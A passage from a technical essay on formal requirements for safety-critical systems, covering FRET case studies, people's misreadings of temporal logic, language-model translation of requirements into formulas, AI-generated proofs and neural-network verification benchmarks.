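$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 3,000 images, this is 0.1%, which at ten images per second would mean one bad reading every 100 seconds on average. The contract allows none. The calculation also requires the test images to be a random sample of what the camera will see. Even then, errors on the road may cluster, because low sun can spoil many images in a row, and a long series of bad readings is more dangerous than an isolated one. The deduction from the contracts to the requirement is still valid, but one of its premises is now only probable.

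Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that the draft of ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for measurable characteristics, such as the expected error, the sensitivity to small changes in the input and the completeness of the data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. The concern is reasonable, because even a perfect record of the training process establishes only where the weights came from. However, test results can't be interpreted without such records, because a small error means little if some test images were also in the training set or if the engineers discarded the difficult ones.

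The FAA's first agreed example was an easier case than the car's detector. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier that employs one of the paper's authors, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It is a level D function, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can in principle use that algorithm to check the network's output for any input. No algorithm gives the true distance to a car in an arbitrary photograph, so the detector's engineers depend on laser measurements of the scenes they recorded.

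## What case studies of formalised requirements found

Writing requirements formally, checking them for conflicts and linking them to hazards takes up the time of people who know the system well. Published case studies describe what some teams gained from this work. A recent one, *Plenty to FRET About*, concerns a robot that helps people get dressed.

### A robot that helps people dress

The robot finds a garment, approaches the person and guides the garment over their arm. An earlier hazard analysis had led to 146 requirements in English. For hazards caused by the robot itself, the analysts had considered what would happen if the robot left out an action, acted when it shouldn't, acted too early or too late, or used a wrong value.

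A specialist in dressing robots first went through all 146 requirements and added background. Two researchers then translated them into FRETish, and the specialist and a FRET expert checked every result. The work took ten weeks. It required about ten hours of discussion with the specialist, or roughly four minutes per requirement, in addition to the researchers' own hours.

Some phrases needed numbers before they could be formalised. "Timely" became 30 seconds in some requirements and 5 time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The specialist chose these numbers from experience with laboratory experiments. Though precise, they may not be right for a robot in someone's home. With a bound of 0.9, the robot could miss one in ten potential collisions and still meet the requirement.

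The researchers split some of the 146 requirements and merged others, which left 117 distinct formal ones. One English requirement was for the robot to track the person's position, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. The researchers split it into three requirements, all of which the robot must satisfy, and this removed the ambiguity of "and/or". The first, to pause and remind the person to keep still when there is a risk of collision, was identical to a requirement from a different stage of dressing.

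However, requirements that differ in English can end up with the same formula. One requirement has the robot listen for speech while it plays audio feedback, and another has it stop the audio when the person speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence about stopping the audio, which left out the requirement to listen.

FRET's realisability check found that, in four of the six categories of requirements, some groups were unrealisable at the first step because the robot's starting condition was unspecified. The researchers left this for future work. The check was also incomplete. Among the safety requirements alone, the solver crashed on one group and ran out of time on two.

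The other problem was that two requirements for spoken commands conflicted. If a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately. If the robot hears only part of a command, or noise drowns it out, it must use several channels of communication before confirming. When a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot cannot meet both requirements, because it would have to confirm the command immediately and also use several channels first.

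The researchers proposed changing the first rule so that it too requires several channels before confirmation. They repeated the check but did not publish the outcome. The rules no longer clash because, under the definition of "before", a robot that never confirms a command satisfies them all. But the change also weakens the first rule, which no longer requires the robot to confirm an ambiguous command.

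### Four earlier studies

*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) applies FRET to problems that Lockheed Martin published as a test for formal tools. The problems come with models in Simulink, a graphical tool for designing and simulating control systems, so the researchers could check the designs against the requirements. *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) describes work with an aerospace company on the controller of an airliner's engine. *Integrating Formal Verification and Assurance* (Bourbouh, Farrell and colleagues) uses an invented example, an indoor rover that inspects hot spots on a grid and recharges when necessary. *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues, 2022) sets out requirements written for an almost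 finished system, a spacecraft arm that grasps spent rocket motors.

| System | Starting point | Formal requirements | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressing robot | 146 requirements from a hazard analysis | 117 | two researchers, a domain expert and a FRET expert |
| Lockheed Martin problems | 74 requirements and ten models | 69 | a control engineer, a requirements expert and a verification expert |
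| Engine controller | 14 requirements, 20 test cases and a model | 42 | academics and the company's scientists |
| Inspection rover | 25 hazards | 28 | four formal-methods experts |
| Debris grasping | an existing program and hardware | 20 | formal-methods researchers and engineers |

### Vague wording and missing timing

The engine controller's requirements use the phrase "under sensor faults" without defining it. The team learned from the company's test cases and scientists that it means a reading is missing or too far from its nominal value. The requirements also list three "control objectives" after "e.g.", and the company confirmed that no others mattered for this controller. Two of Lockheed Martin's requirements remained unclear even to the team's control engineer, so the team did not formalise them.

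Each of the 28 detailed requirements for the engine gained a condition for when it stops applying, which the English version had left out. In most of them, the controller has to respond from the moment a measured value is too far from its target until that value is close enough again. The team learned these conditions mainly by asking the company. Farrell and colleagues stress that much of the new detail came from these discussions rather than from existing documents.

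Translating requirements into formal language can also add mistakes. One of the company's test cases describes a sensor value that deviates by "at most" R per cent, but the formal requirement covers deviations of more than R and doesn't mention per cent. The team may have settled this in a meeting, but the paper doesn't explain the change. The grasping study has a clearer error. Its English requirement specifies "several" candidate grasping points, but the formal version requires only a list of length at least zero, which every list satisfies.

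Timing varied widely between the studies. In the dressing study, 82 of the 117 requirements use "immediately" or "before", and only four have no timing. In Farrell and colleagues' 2025 account of four FRET projects, 17 of the 20 grasping requirements use "eventually" or have no timing, which FRET treats alike. One of these is that the camera's set of measured points must not be empty. Under FRET's interpretation, a camera that delivers a single usable image and then fails would comply. The monitor that the team built for this requirement checks that the set is *never* empty, which is surely what they meant, but they left the wrong timing in the requirement itself.

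### Conflicts and missing assumptions

Under one of Lockheed Martin's requirements, an autopilot switches from its transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. Under another, it switches from transition to normal operation when the system is supported and the sensor data are good. Both conditions can hold at once. The researchers discovered this when they checked the model against the second requirement using the model checker Kind2, which returned a counterexample in which the pilot was in control and the data were good. The second requirement held once they added "and the pilot is not in control" to its condition.

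The rover study is mostly about missing assumptions. The team added a component that checks the map for contradictions, such as a charging station in the same square as an obstacle, and confirms that the rover starts in the correct position. They also recorded the assumption that the charging station's position is fixed in advance, because otherwise the rover can't calculate whether it has enough charge to get back. These results are useful, but they came from the hazard analysis, which the team did before writing anything in FRETish, so they are evidence for hazard analysis and not for formal notation.

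### Defects in designs and limits of hardware

The best example of a real defect is in Lockheed Martin's model of a small aircraft. Roll hold is an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft's bank angle steady. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when this mode starts, the autopilot shall aim for 30 degrees in the same direction. Mavridou and colleagues needed three attempts to express this:

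1. The first version took effect only when the condition became true, and FRET's simulator showed them that this was not what they wanted.
2. The second applied at every step, although the English refers only to the moment when the mode starts.
3. The third applied at exactly that moment, and Kind2 found that the model violated it.

In the counterexample, the aircraft rolls 90 degrees in a fortieth of a second, which no aircraft of this kind can do. However, the researchers then proved that in these cases the model always stores the bank angle from one step earlier, however large that angle is. An aircraft banked steadily at 45 degrees would therefore get a target of 45 degrees instead of 30, a failure that could realistically occur.

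Kind2 analysed 64 of the Lockheed Martin requirements with a two-hour limit. It proved 23, rejected 23 and left 18 undecided, including all four requirements for a small neural network with two inputs. The rejections don't all indicate defects, since some reflect conflicts between requirements and others may be artefacts of the analysis. For example, Kind2 can't handle cosines, so the researchers specified only that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, and Kind2 returned a counterexample in which the cosine of 0 was 0. Another requirement seemed to hold but was true only vacuously, because it covered a mode of the aircraft model that can never occur.

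The grasping study went furthest towards a physical system. The team proved several requirements with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks programs against stated conditions. The proofs cover a simplified copy of the program, because Dafny lacks the libraries the original uses. The team also built monitors for eight of the 20 requirements and ran them on recordings from a simulator and from a laboratory testbed with two robot arms. They neither proved nor monitored three others. One of these required the camera to be at least 0.5 m from the target, and the team met it by positioning the camera accordingly.

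Every monitored requirement held in the simulator, but two failed on the testbed. The arm had to pull the captured motor back by 0.3 to 0.5 m, but its safety mode stopped it sooner. The gripper had to apply its maximum force of 180 newtons, which it did not always reach. The team changed the requirements to 0.2 to 0.5 m and 100 to 180 newtons and did not change the hardware.

The automated car's engineers would be doing the same if they found that the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² and changed the requirement from 5 to 4. That is acceptable only if the rest of the argument still works with the new number, and for the car it does not. The grasping team chose the new range of forces by experiment. They also tested the monitors by reducing the grip to 40 newtons. The motor slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations.

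### The cost of formalising

The engine team met the company for an hour each month over ten months, with extra meetings as needed. That is at least 43 minutes for each of the 14 English requirements, about ten times as long as for the dressing robot. The comparison is rough, because the engine's requirements were more abstract and tripled in number. The company's scientists thought the effort was worthwhile. They found the FRETish versions "much more clear" and valued FRET "because it forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English.

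Formal requirements also need further work before engineers can use them to verify a design. In *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2021) report that FRET automatically generates contracts for a Simulink model. Engineers still have to match the variables in the requirements to signals in the model and insert the contracts themselves. If they use a different verification tool, they usually have to translate the requirements by hand. According to the 2025 account, the team also had difficulty attaching the contracts to the company's engine model because of its size.

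Proofs can be harder still. In the rover study, Kind2 timed out on some properties, so the team proved them in Event-B instead. One challenge in a 2022 verification contest was a small step of the grasping program that thins out a cloud of measured points. No team proved that the result was a correct thinned-out version of the original, and the best three scored two out of five.

### Would careful reading have found the same faults?

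None of these studies had a control group, so nobody knows how many of the faults a second team would have found by reviewing the same English requirements for the same number of hours without formal notation. The dressing team didn't record how many points needed clarification, and nobody independently rated how serious the faults were.

The people who did these studies were also unusual. The Lockheed Martin team included FRET's developers. The engine study was, as far as its authors knew, the first report on an industrial case by people who had not developed the tool, though one of the developers helped them. Marie Farrell co-wrote the other four studies in the table and has since helped to extend FRETish. In the rover study, the same four experts invented the mission, wrote the requirements and formalised them. An ordinary engineering team might take longer, or misread its own formulas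 more often.

How each kind of fault came to light gives some idea of what an informal review could have achieved:

| Kind of fault | Example | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "sensor faults" | translation and questions to the company |
| Compound or duplicate requirement | three duties joined by "and/or" | translation and comparison of the results |
| Missing timing | "timely" | translation and questions to an expert |
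| Conflict | confirming a command at once or only later | realisability check |
| Missing assumption | the robot's starting state | realisability check |
| Defect in the system | no 30-degree limit on the bank angle | model checker |

The objection is strong for the first three kinds. A reviewer with a checklist could ask what "timely" means and how many duties a sentence contains. Writing a requirement in FRETish doesn't answer these questions, and it doesn't always require the writer to consider them, since the writer can leave out the timing.

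The best reply concerns the other three. The dressing robot's 117 formal requirements make 6,786 pairs, and a conflict can involve three requirements at once. A careful reader could find the clash over confirming commands, but would have to compare two rules from different hazards and imagine a command that is both ambiguous and incomplete. A solver checks such combinations systematically, if it finishes, and can repeat the check after every change, while reviewers would have to reread the requirements. The missing 30-degree limit is a fault in the model, so reviewing the English requirements alone could not have found it, though ordinary simulation tests might have.

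In the dressing study, a specialist reviewed all 146 requirements in English before the translation began, and the team still found vague terms, duplicates and a conflict afterwards. This is only weak evidence that translation exposes faults that a review in English would miss, because the specialist's task was to add context, not to look for faults. A fair test would give two teams the same number of hours and the same requirements, with known faults, and let only one team use the tools.

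## Whether a formula says what was meant

A solver can check whether requirements conflict, and a model checker can check whether a design satisfies them, but neither can detect that a formula differs from what its writer meant. For example, FRET turns a braking requirement without timing into $G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F\,\textit{braking})$, which is consistent and realisable but allows any delay before braking. Somebody has to notice this by reading the formula or using a tool.

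### Can people read temporal logic?

Researchers often justify formal specifications by saying that people can understand them, whereas nobody can read the weights of a neural network. To look for evidence of this, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim about temporal logic. Three cited social-science research in support, but none had asked anyone other than the authors to interpret the formulas.

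The three researchers, who work at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 games of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it fetches a flag and brings it home without running into a red player, and red players never move. Each game came with rules in signal temporal logic that limited how the blue team could move, and participants had to choose one of three answers:

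- Every plan that obeys the rules wins, so the rules are valid.
- Some plan obeys the rules but loses.
- No plan can obey the rules.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have given 33%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants answered "valid" more often than not, both when the rules were valid and when they allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, although the question was about all plans. In a safety review, wrongly accepting rules is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting them because it lets faulty rules through.

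Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, with a correlation of 0.28. The 13 who were familiar with them were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, though the group was too small to rule out a modest difference. The experiment also compared three displays: the raw formula, an indented English version and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but it didn't measurably improve their accuracy.

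### From a game to an engineering review

The results may understate how well engineers would do. Most participants were new to the notation, and all were new to the task. They worked without tools, and a wrong answer cost them 67 cents. Engineers know their system, discuss its requirements and can run simulations. For reasons like these, Siu and colleagues don't apply their percentages to validating real robots.

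On the other hand, the formulas had at most 49 symbols and the opponents stood still, whereas real traffic moves and its rules take far more symbols to write. Knowing the subject can also mislead a reader. In earlier experiments that Siu and colleagues summarise, people trained in the formal language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned real things. Someone who reads the name gap_unsafe may likewise think about what a car ought to do and overlook what the formula requires.

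The task also limits the conclusion. Participants received the rules of the game ($E$ in Jackson's notation) and the formula ($S$), and had to decide whether winning ($R$) follows. A computer can do this check when all three are formal, so the experiment is mainly a reason not to leave the check to people. It is weaker evidence about whether a reviewer would notice that a formula differs from an English sentence.

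### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested that second skill. Over two years, they surveyed three successive groups of students on a university logic course, as well as 29 researchers who already knew linear temporal logic. They used the first group to collect typical mistakes. The table gives the share of wrong translations in the later rounds:

| Task | 57 students, 2021 | 29 researchers, 2021 | 11 students, 2022 |
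|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues also asked participants to judge whether a single run satisfied a formula. They found misconceptions in only 82 of 728 answers, but these were yes-or-no questions, which people can often get right by guessing.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Without the outer $G$, the formula $\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F_{\le 2}\,\textit{braking}$ applies only to the first step of the drive. FRET adds the $G$ automatically when a user types "whenever". Another common mistake was to believe that "$p$ until $q$" is true even if $q$ never happens. Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of this belief, which is wrong for the operator $U$ but correct for "until" in FRETish.

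A third mistake also caught researchers. The task was to express that a red light is on in exactly one state, and a typical wrong answer was

$$F(\textit{red} \wedge X\,G\,\neg\textit{red}).$$

This only requires the light to be on at some step and off at every later step, so it also accepts a light that flickers ten times before going out. The writers seem to have read "eventually" as "at the first opportunity", and Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper. Their study began after a talk in which a roboticist introducing the logic made a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

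### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula instead. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 15 requirements from existing software documents. Each model saw two examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions. Newcomb and Ochoa checked all 450 formulas by hand.

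| Model | Single attempts that were correct | Requirements with at least one correct attempt in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% | 93% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% | 87% |

About a quarter of the formulas were wrong. The second column of results is less useful in practice, because someone has to pick the correct attempt out of the five.

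The models failed most often on a requirement that looks simple. It permits a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of the attempts were correct. A typical wrong formula was

$$G\big((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \to X\,m\big),$$

where $a$ means that an automatic mode is active, $e$ and $h$ are the two exceptions, and $m$ means that the system permits the override. The formula requires the override to be available when neither exception applies, but it doesn't restrict anything when one does. A system that always permits the override would satisfy it. By contrast, every attempt was correct on a longer requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa had rated hard, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens. Its English already had the structure of an "until" formula.

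Each model also generated a plain-English explanation of its formula. For readers who don't know temporal logic, Newcomb and Ochoa recommend combining these explanations with ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. They did not test whether this helps those readers find more errors, and the capture-the-flag experiment suggests that people may like a display that doesn't make them more accurate.

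### Runs on which the candidates disagree

NeuroSTAR uses a different approach, in which several translations check one another. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NEUROSTAR*, rely on the fact that a program can compare two formulas exactly, even if no program can compare a formula with English. The method has five steps:

1. Two language models, each at a more and a less random setting, write four candidate formulas.
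2. A program rejects candidates with faulty syntax or undefined propositions.
3. It converts each remaining candidate into an automaton and computes the runs on which that candidate disagrees with the others.
4. A language model judges whether the English allows each of a small sample of these runs.
5. The verdicts go back to the generators, which revise their formulas. The cycle repeats until enough candidates agree or nearly agree.

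Let $L_i$ be the set of runs that candidate $i$ accepts. Step 3 computes two sets for each candidate:

$$U_i = L_i \setminus \bigcup_{j \ne i} L_j \qquad\quad V_i = \Big(\bigcup_{j \ne i} L_j\Big) \setminus L_i$$

$U_i$ contains the runs that only candidate $i$ accepts, a sign that the candidate may be too permissive. $V_i$ contains the runs that candidate $i$ rejects but at least one other candidate accepts, a sign that it may be too strict. Suppose one candidate for the car has the one-second deadline and another has a plain "eventually". If the car brakes after three seconds, the first candidate rejects the run and the second accepts it. The judge only has to decide whether "within one second" allows that run, which is much easier than writing the formula.

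If all candidates agree from the start, the method accepts the shared formula without further checks. Saha and colleagues chose this because in their tests the models were much more likely to agree on a correct formula than on a wrong one.

Before measuring accuracy, Saha and colleagues audited four benchmarks used in earlier work. In one, 76 of the 100 test examples also appeared in the training data. Others contained sentences with two reasonable readings, such as "First go to A, then proceed to B and stay there," which may or may not forbid visiting B before A. The reference formulas consistently allowed the early visit, so a method trained on the same data could learn that convention, while any other method had to guess. The researchers removed 60 ambiguous examples from two benchmarks.

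The clean-up had a large effect. On one of these benchmarks, made up of artificial sentences, NeuroSTAR's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 100%, so all of its apparent errors had been in the ambiguous sentences. On the other, made up of instructions for robots, it rose from 87.8% to 96.4%. Without the comparison of runs, the same models did only slightly worse, scoring 86.2% on the robot instructions before the clean-up and 93.4% afterwards.

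### Virginia's driving law

The robot instructions average nine words. For harder material, Saha and colleagues used Virginia's driving code. Earlier researchers had identified 114 of its 207 sections as relevant to automated driving and written formulas for six by hand. The remaining 108 average 273 words and contain exceptions and references to other sections. The four generators produced identical first formulas for 84.7% of the robot instructions but only 23.1% of the law sections. Most of the differences on the law sections were in meaning, since only 25.0% of the sections had equivalent formulas.

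The candidates eventually converged for 107 sections, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. No reference formulas exist for the other 106, so for each formula the researchers had a program produce one short run that violates it. Two researchers judged whether the run also broke the law, and a third joined if they disagreed. For 89 of the 106 sections (84%), the majority judged that the run broke the law.

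A correct formula must pass this test, but a wrong formula can pass too. It covers a single forbidden run and none of the runs that the formula permits. The paper's own showcase is a section that requires drivers to pull over for an emergency vehicle and stay there until it has passed. Without the clause about police officers, the formula is

$$G\big(e \to F\big(s \wedge ((s\;U\;\neg e) \vee G\,s)\big)\big),$$

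where $e$ means that an emergency vehicle is approaching with lights and siren, and $s$ means that the car has stopped at the roadside. The following run satisfies it:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency vehicle approaching ($e$) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Car stopped at the roadside ($s$) | no | no | no | yes |

The car blocks the emergency vehicle, lets it squeeze past and only then pulls over. The formula accepts this because "eventually" has no deadline and "until it has passed" is already true at step 3. The shortest runs that violate the formula show a car that isn't at the roadside at all, so a reviewer can't discover the problem from them. The law sets no deadline either. It requires drivers to pull over as quickly as conditions permit, and somebody has to turn that into a number.

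Saha and colleagues consider the vocabulary of propositions the main limitation. A language model had prepared a list of 352 propositions for the whole code, but many laws needed propositions that weren't on it. One section defines aggressive driving through a list of acts such as speeding and following too closely. Its formula was "always not aggressive driving", which replaces the whole list with a single proposition. A run with aggressive driving does break this law, but the formula can't be used to test a car until someone defines the proposition.

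### Asking the user and auditing the set

When the English has two readings, even a better translator can't determine which one the writer meant, so the tool ClarifySTL (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) asks the user questions before it translates. In the paper's example, if a signal $x_1$ rises above 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150 of a recording, a second signal, $x_2$, has to fall for 30 seconds. The tool asks how much $x_2$ should fall, and the user answers 0.5. It also asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. In an evaluation with people, the tool clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements.

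Good questions don't guarantee a good formula, though. The example ends with

$$F_{[10,150]}(x_1 > 0.2) \to G_{[0,30]}(x_2 < 0.5).$$

Under the standard rules, the second half of the formula covers the first 30 seconds of the recording, no matter when $x_1$ exceeds 0.2. It also requires $x_2$ to stay below 0.5, but the user wanted a decrease of 0.5. The final translation left out both answers.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026) presents VeriMed, which looks for ambiguity by translating each requirement into a formula five times and using a solver to check whether the results are equivalent. Of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine, 12 produced conflicting formulas. Two requirements, for example, set thresholds for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed at exactly 200. A language model then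 rewrote the 12 requirements until all five translations of each agreed. This shows that the new wording has one stable reading, but not that the reading is right for patients, so a person still has to approve it.

VeriMed also checks the whole set of requirements for conflicts, conditions that can never arise and requirements that follow from others. It flagged an alarm for low pressure in the blood returning to the patient, which is logically redundant because another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the alarm limit. An engineer would probably keep the alarm anyway, since it warns people if the pressure does fall. VeriMed doesn't use temporal logic, so it can only approximate requirements such as "the pump stops and remains stopped".

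### Cheap proofs

Until recently, proofs were the most laborious part of formal verification. Verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*. Kleppmann expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce and the specification to become the hard part, because people would still have to know whether the proved properties were the ones they cared about.

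Formal proofs have since become easier to produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents proved the theorem in a little under two weeks in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. An accompanying Anthropic paper gives the proof's length as about 13 million lines. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the output would cost about $300,000 at list prices, but the figure is only illustrative because Anthropic used an internal model.

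The same is happening in software. Lean (2026) quotes an engineer on Microsoft's cryptographic library as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) mentions a verification project for which Claude wrote a billion lines in Rocq, a language similar to Lean. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system that also writes the specifications, with almost no human labour. The system produced over 1,200 checked theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

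The checker verifies the 13 million lines of proof, so people only need to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries, and Lean's mathematical library already contained a version for comparison, but a carmaker has no such reference for "the gap is unsafe".

A wrong formal statement can make a proof worthless. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a translation model received the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the correct value is 45). The model declared $x$ to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, so the claim became vacuously true, and a checker would accept its proof. A braking requirement that applies only when the measured gap is below −1 m would be just as easy to prove for any controller.

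Tolmach and Klaus, whose company does verification work, also cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's mathematical statements passed Lean's checks but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited a benchmark for verified programs and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries.

Keles points out that a researcher who spent years on a proof had a reputation to protect and was unlikely to prove something trivial, and that other experts then reviewed and used the result. A proof produced overnight has neither safeguard. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they proved and every assumption the proof depends on.

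A person can confirm a bug without trusting the specification, so the faults in the drone's autopilot are real even if some of the 1,200 theorems are pointless. Proofs that take little effort can also help engineers validate a formula. They can list the consequences they expect from it and have a machine try to prove each one. If the machine fails to prove that the car brakes within one second, for example, the engineers can discover that the formula lacks a deadline.

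### Four ways to check a formula

The table applies four common methods to the faulty formula $G(\textit{gap\_unsafe} \to F\,\textit{braking})$, which should have had a deadline of one second:

| Method | How it could reveal the fault | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Example runs | An engineer rejects a run in which the car brakes after ten seconds, but the formula accepts it | faults that none of the chosen runs exposes |
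| Translation back into English | "The car eventually brakes" has no deadline | differences that the English smooths over |
| Deliberate mutation | Someone adds a deadline, and a tool returns a run on which the two formulas differ | faults unlike any of the changes tried |
| Second formalisation | Another engineer includes the deadline, and a tool finds the difference | mistakes that both writers make |

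Example runs are the easiest check for people to use, and participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues judged single runs fairly well. But to be useful, the runs have to be close to the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. If the engineer tries only a car that brakes at once and a car that never brakes, the faulty formula classifies both correctly, and the engineer won't notice the fault.

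Translating a formula back into English helps only if someone compares the result with the original sentence. Hall and Eiers instead translated the English back into logic and compared the two formulas. All 64 dialysis requirements passed, but this check tests whether the translator is consistent, not whether the first translation was right. The faulty braking formula could pass too, because "the car eventually brakes" translates back into the same formula.

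Mutation can start from the English or from the formula. Hall and Eiers changed the English, for instance by altering a threshold or reversing an action, and found that the formula changed in 63 of 64 cases. All 64 altered sets of requirements remained consistent, so a consistency check alone would have missed every fault, including the reversal of a rule requiring disconnection and an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33 °C. However, a formula that was wrong from the start would also change when the English does. Mutating the formula is more useful for validation, because each difference between the original and mutated formulas gives the engineer a borderline run to judge.

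A second formalisation is a useful check only to the extent that it is independent of the first. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate instructions into signal temporal logic and repeated each translation five times. Overall, 48% of the translations were wrong, including 78% of those where the repetitions disagreed and 37.5% of those where they agreed. Repeated attempts by one model share its systematic errors, so another model or a person is a better check, though either may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first model.

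Wang and colleagues also measured how well such signals separate wrong translations from correct ones. In pairs of one wrong and one correct translation, the wrong one ranked as more suspicious in 66% of cases using disagreement between repetitions, 63% using translation back into English, and 71% using both; chance would give 50%. For a language about spatial tasks, with a specially trained translator, the combination reached 92%.

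They then used the combined score to decide which formulas a robot may execute, and allowed at most 10% of all instructions to lead to an accepted but wrong formula. For signal temporal logic, the system accepted 34.7% of the translations, so up to 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong without exceeding the limit, an error rate far too high for software that controls a car's brakes.

These scores can help decide which formulas a person should examine first. To counter reviewers' tendency to say yes, Siu and colleagues suggest asking them which of several specifications is valid and adding example runs, though they have not tested either idea. For the braking requirement, a tool could show the versions with and without a deadline, along with a run that satisfies only one of them, in which the car brakes three seconds after the gap becomes unsafe. An engineer who knows no temporal logic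 can still say whether that delay is acceptable.

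## Stating requirements for learned components

A reviewer can check a formula against the requirement "the car brakes within 1 second" because "braking" and "second" have definitions. The automated car's detector receives a camera image, which is a long list of colour values, and nobody has a formula for which lists show a car 30 m away. Engineers therefore can't express the requirement "the detector reports the true distance to the car ahead" as a condition on the detector's inputs and outputs.

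Engineers can still state narrower requirements exactly. They can restrict the outputs for inputs that have a meaning, limit how much the output changes when an image changes slightly, require the outputs to be consistent over time, or work out which errors the rest of the car can tolerate.

### Inputs that have a meaning

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have trained 45 small neural networks to give its advice. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It gives a score to each of five pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict", and the aircraft follows the one with the lowest score. Engineers can describe a dangerous encounter with these five numbers. For example, if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, the network must not choose "clear of conflict":

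$$\forall x \in X_{\text{head-on}}:\quad f_{\text{clear}}(x) > \min_j f_j(x)$$

$X_{\text{head-on}}$ contains infinitely many inputs, so testing can't cover it. A verifier calculates bounds on the output that hold for the whole region. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the requirement holds, it splits the problem and calculates bounds for each part. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, each term of the output $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$ is at most 1, so the first upper bound on the sum is 2. If the verifier splits the range at zero, one term is zero in each half and the bound drops to 1, which is the true maximum.

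*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with a property. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47, and three tools settled every one with a limit of 116 seconds each. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took days and some never finished.

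If the automated car's controller were a network, engineers could state "full braking whenever the measured gap is below 40 m" in the same way. But such a property takes the five numbers, or the measured gap, as given, so it doesn't protect against a sensor that reports the wrong distance. The network may also do anything in encounters that no property covers.

### Small changes to an image

For a network that reads images, the most common property is *local robustness*. Let $x$ be one particular image and $f(x)$ the gap that the detector reads from it. The property requires the reading to stay within $\delta$ as long as no colour value changes by more than $\varepsilon$:

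$$\forall x':\quad \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \;\to\; |f(x') - f(x)| \le \delta$$

For a network that sorts images into classes, the class has to stay the same. Verifiers can now handle some large networks, as these results of the best tools in the 2026 competition show:

| Network | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights | small changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 properties proved |
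| A small version of the object detector YOLO, for images of 52 × 52 pixels | small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved, 6 open |
| 100 networks that recognise indoor objects | tiny camera movements, for instance a hundredth of a millimetre | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 open |
| Three networks that recognise traffic signs | colour values change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 | none of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

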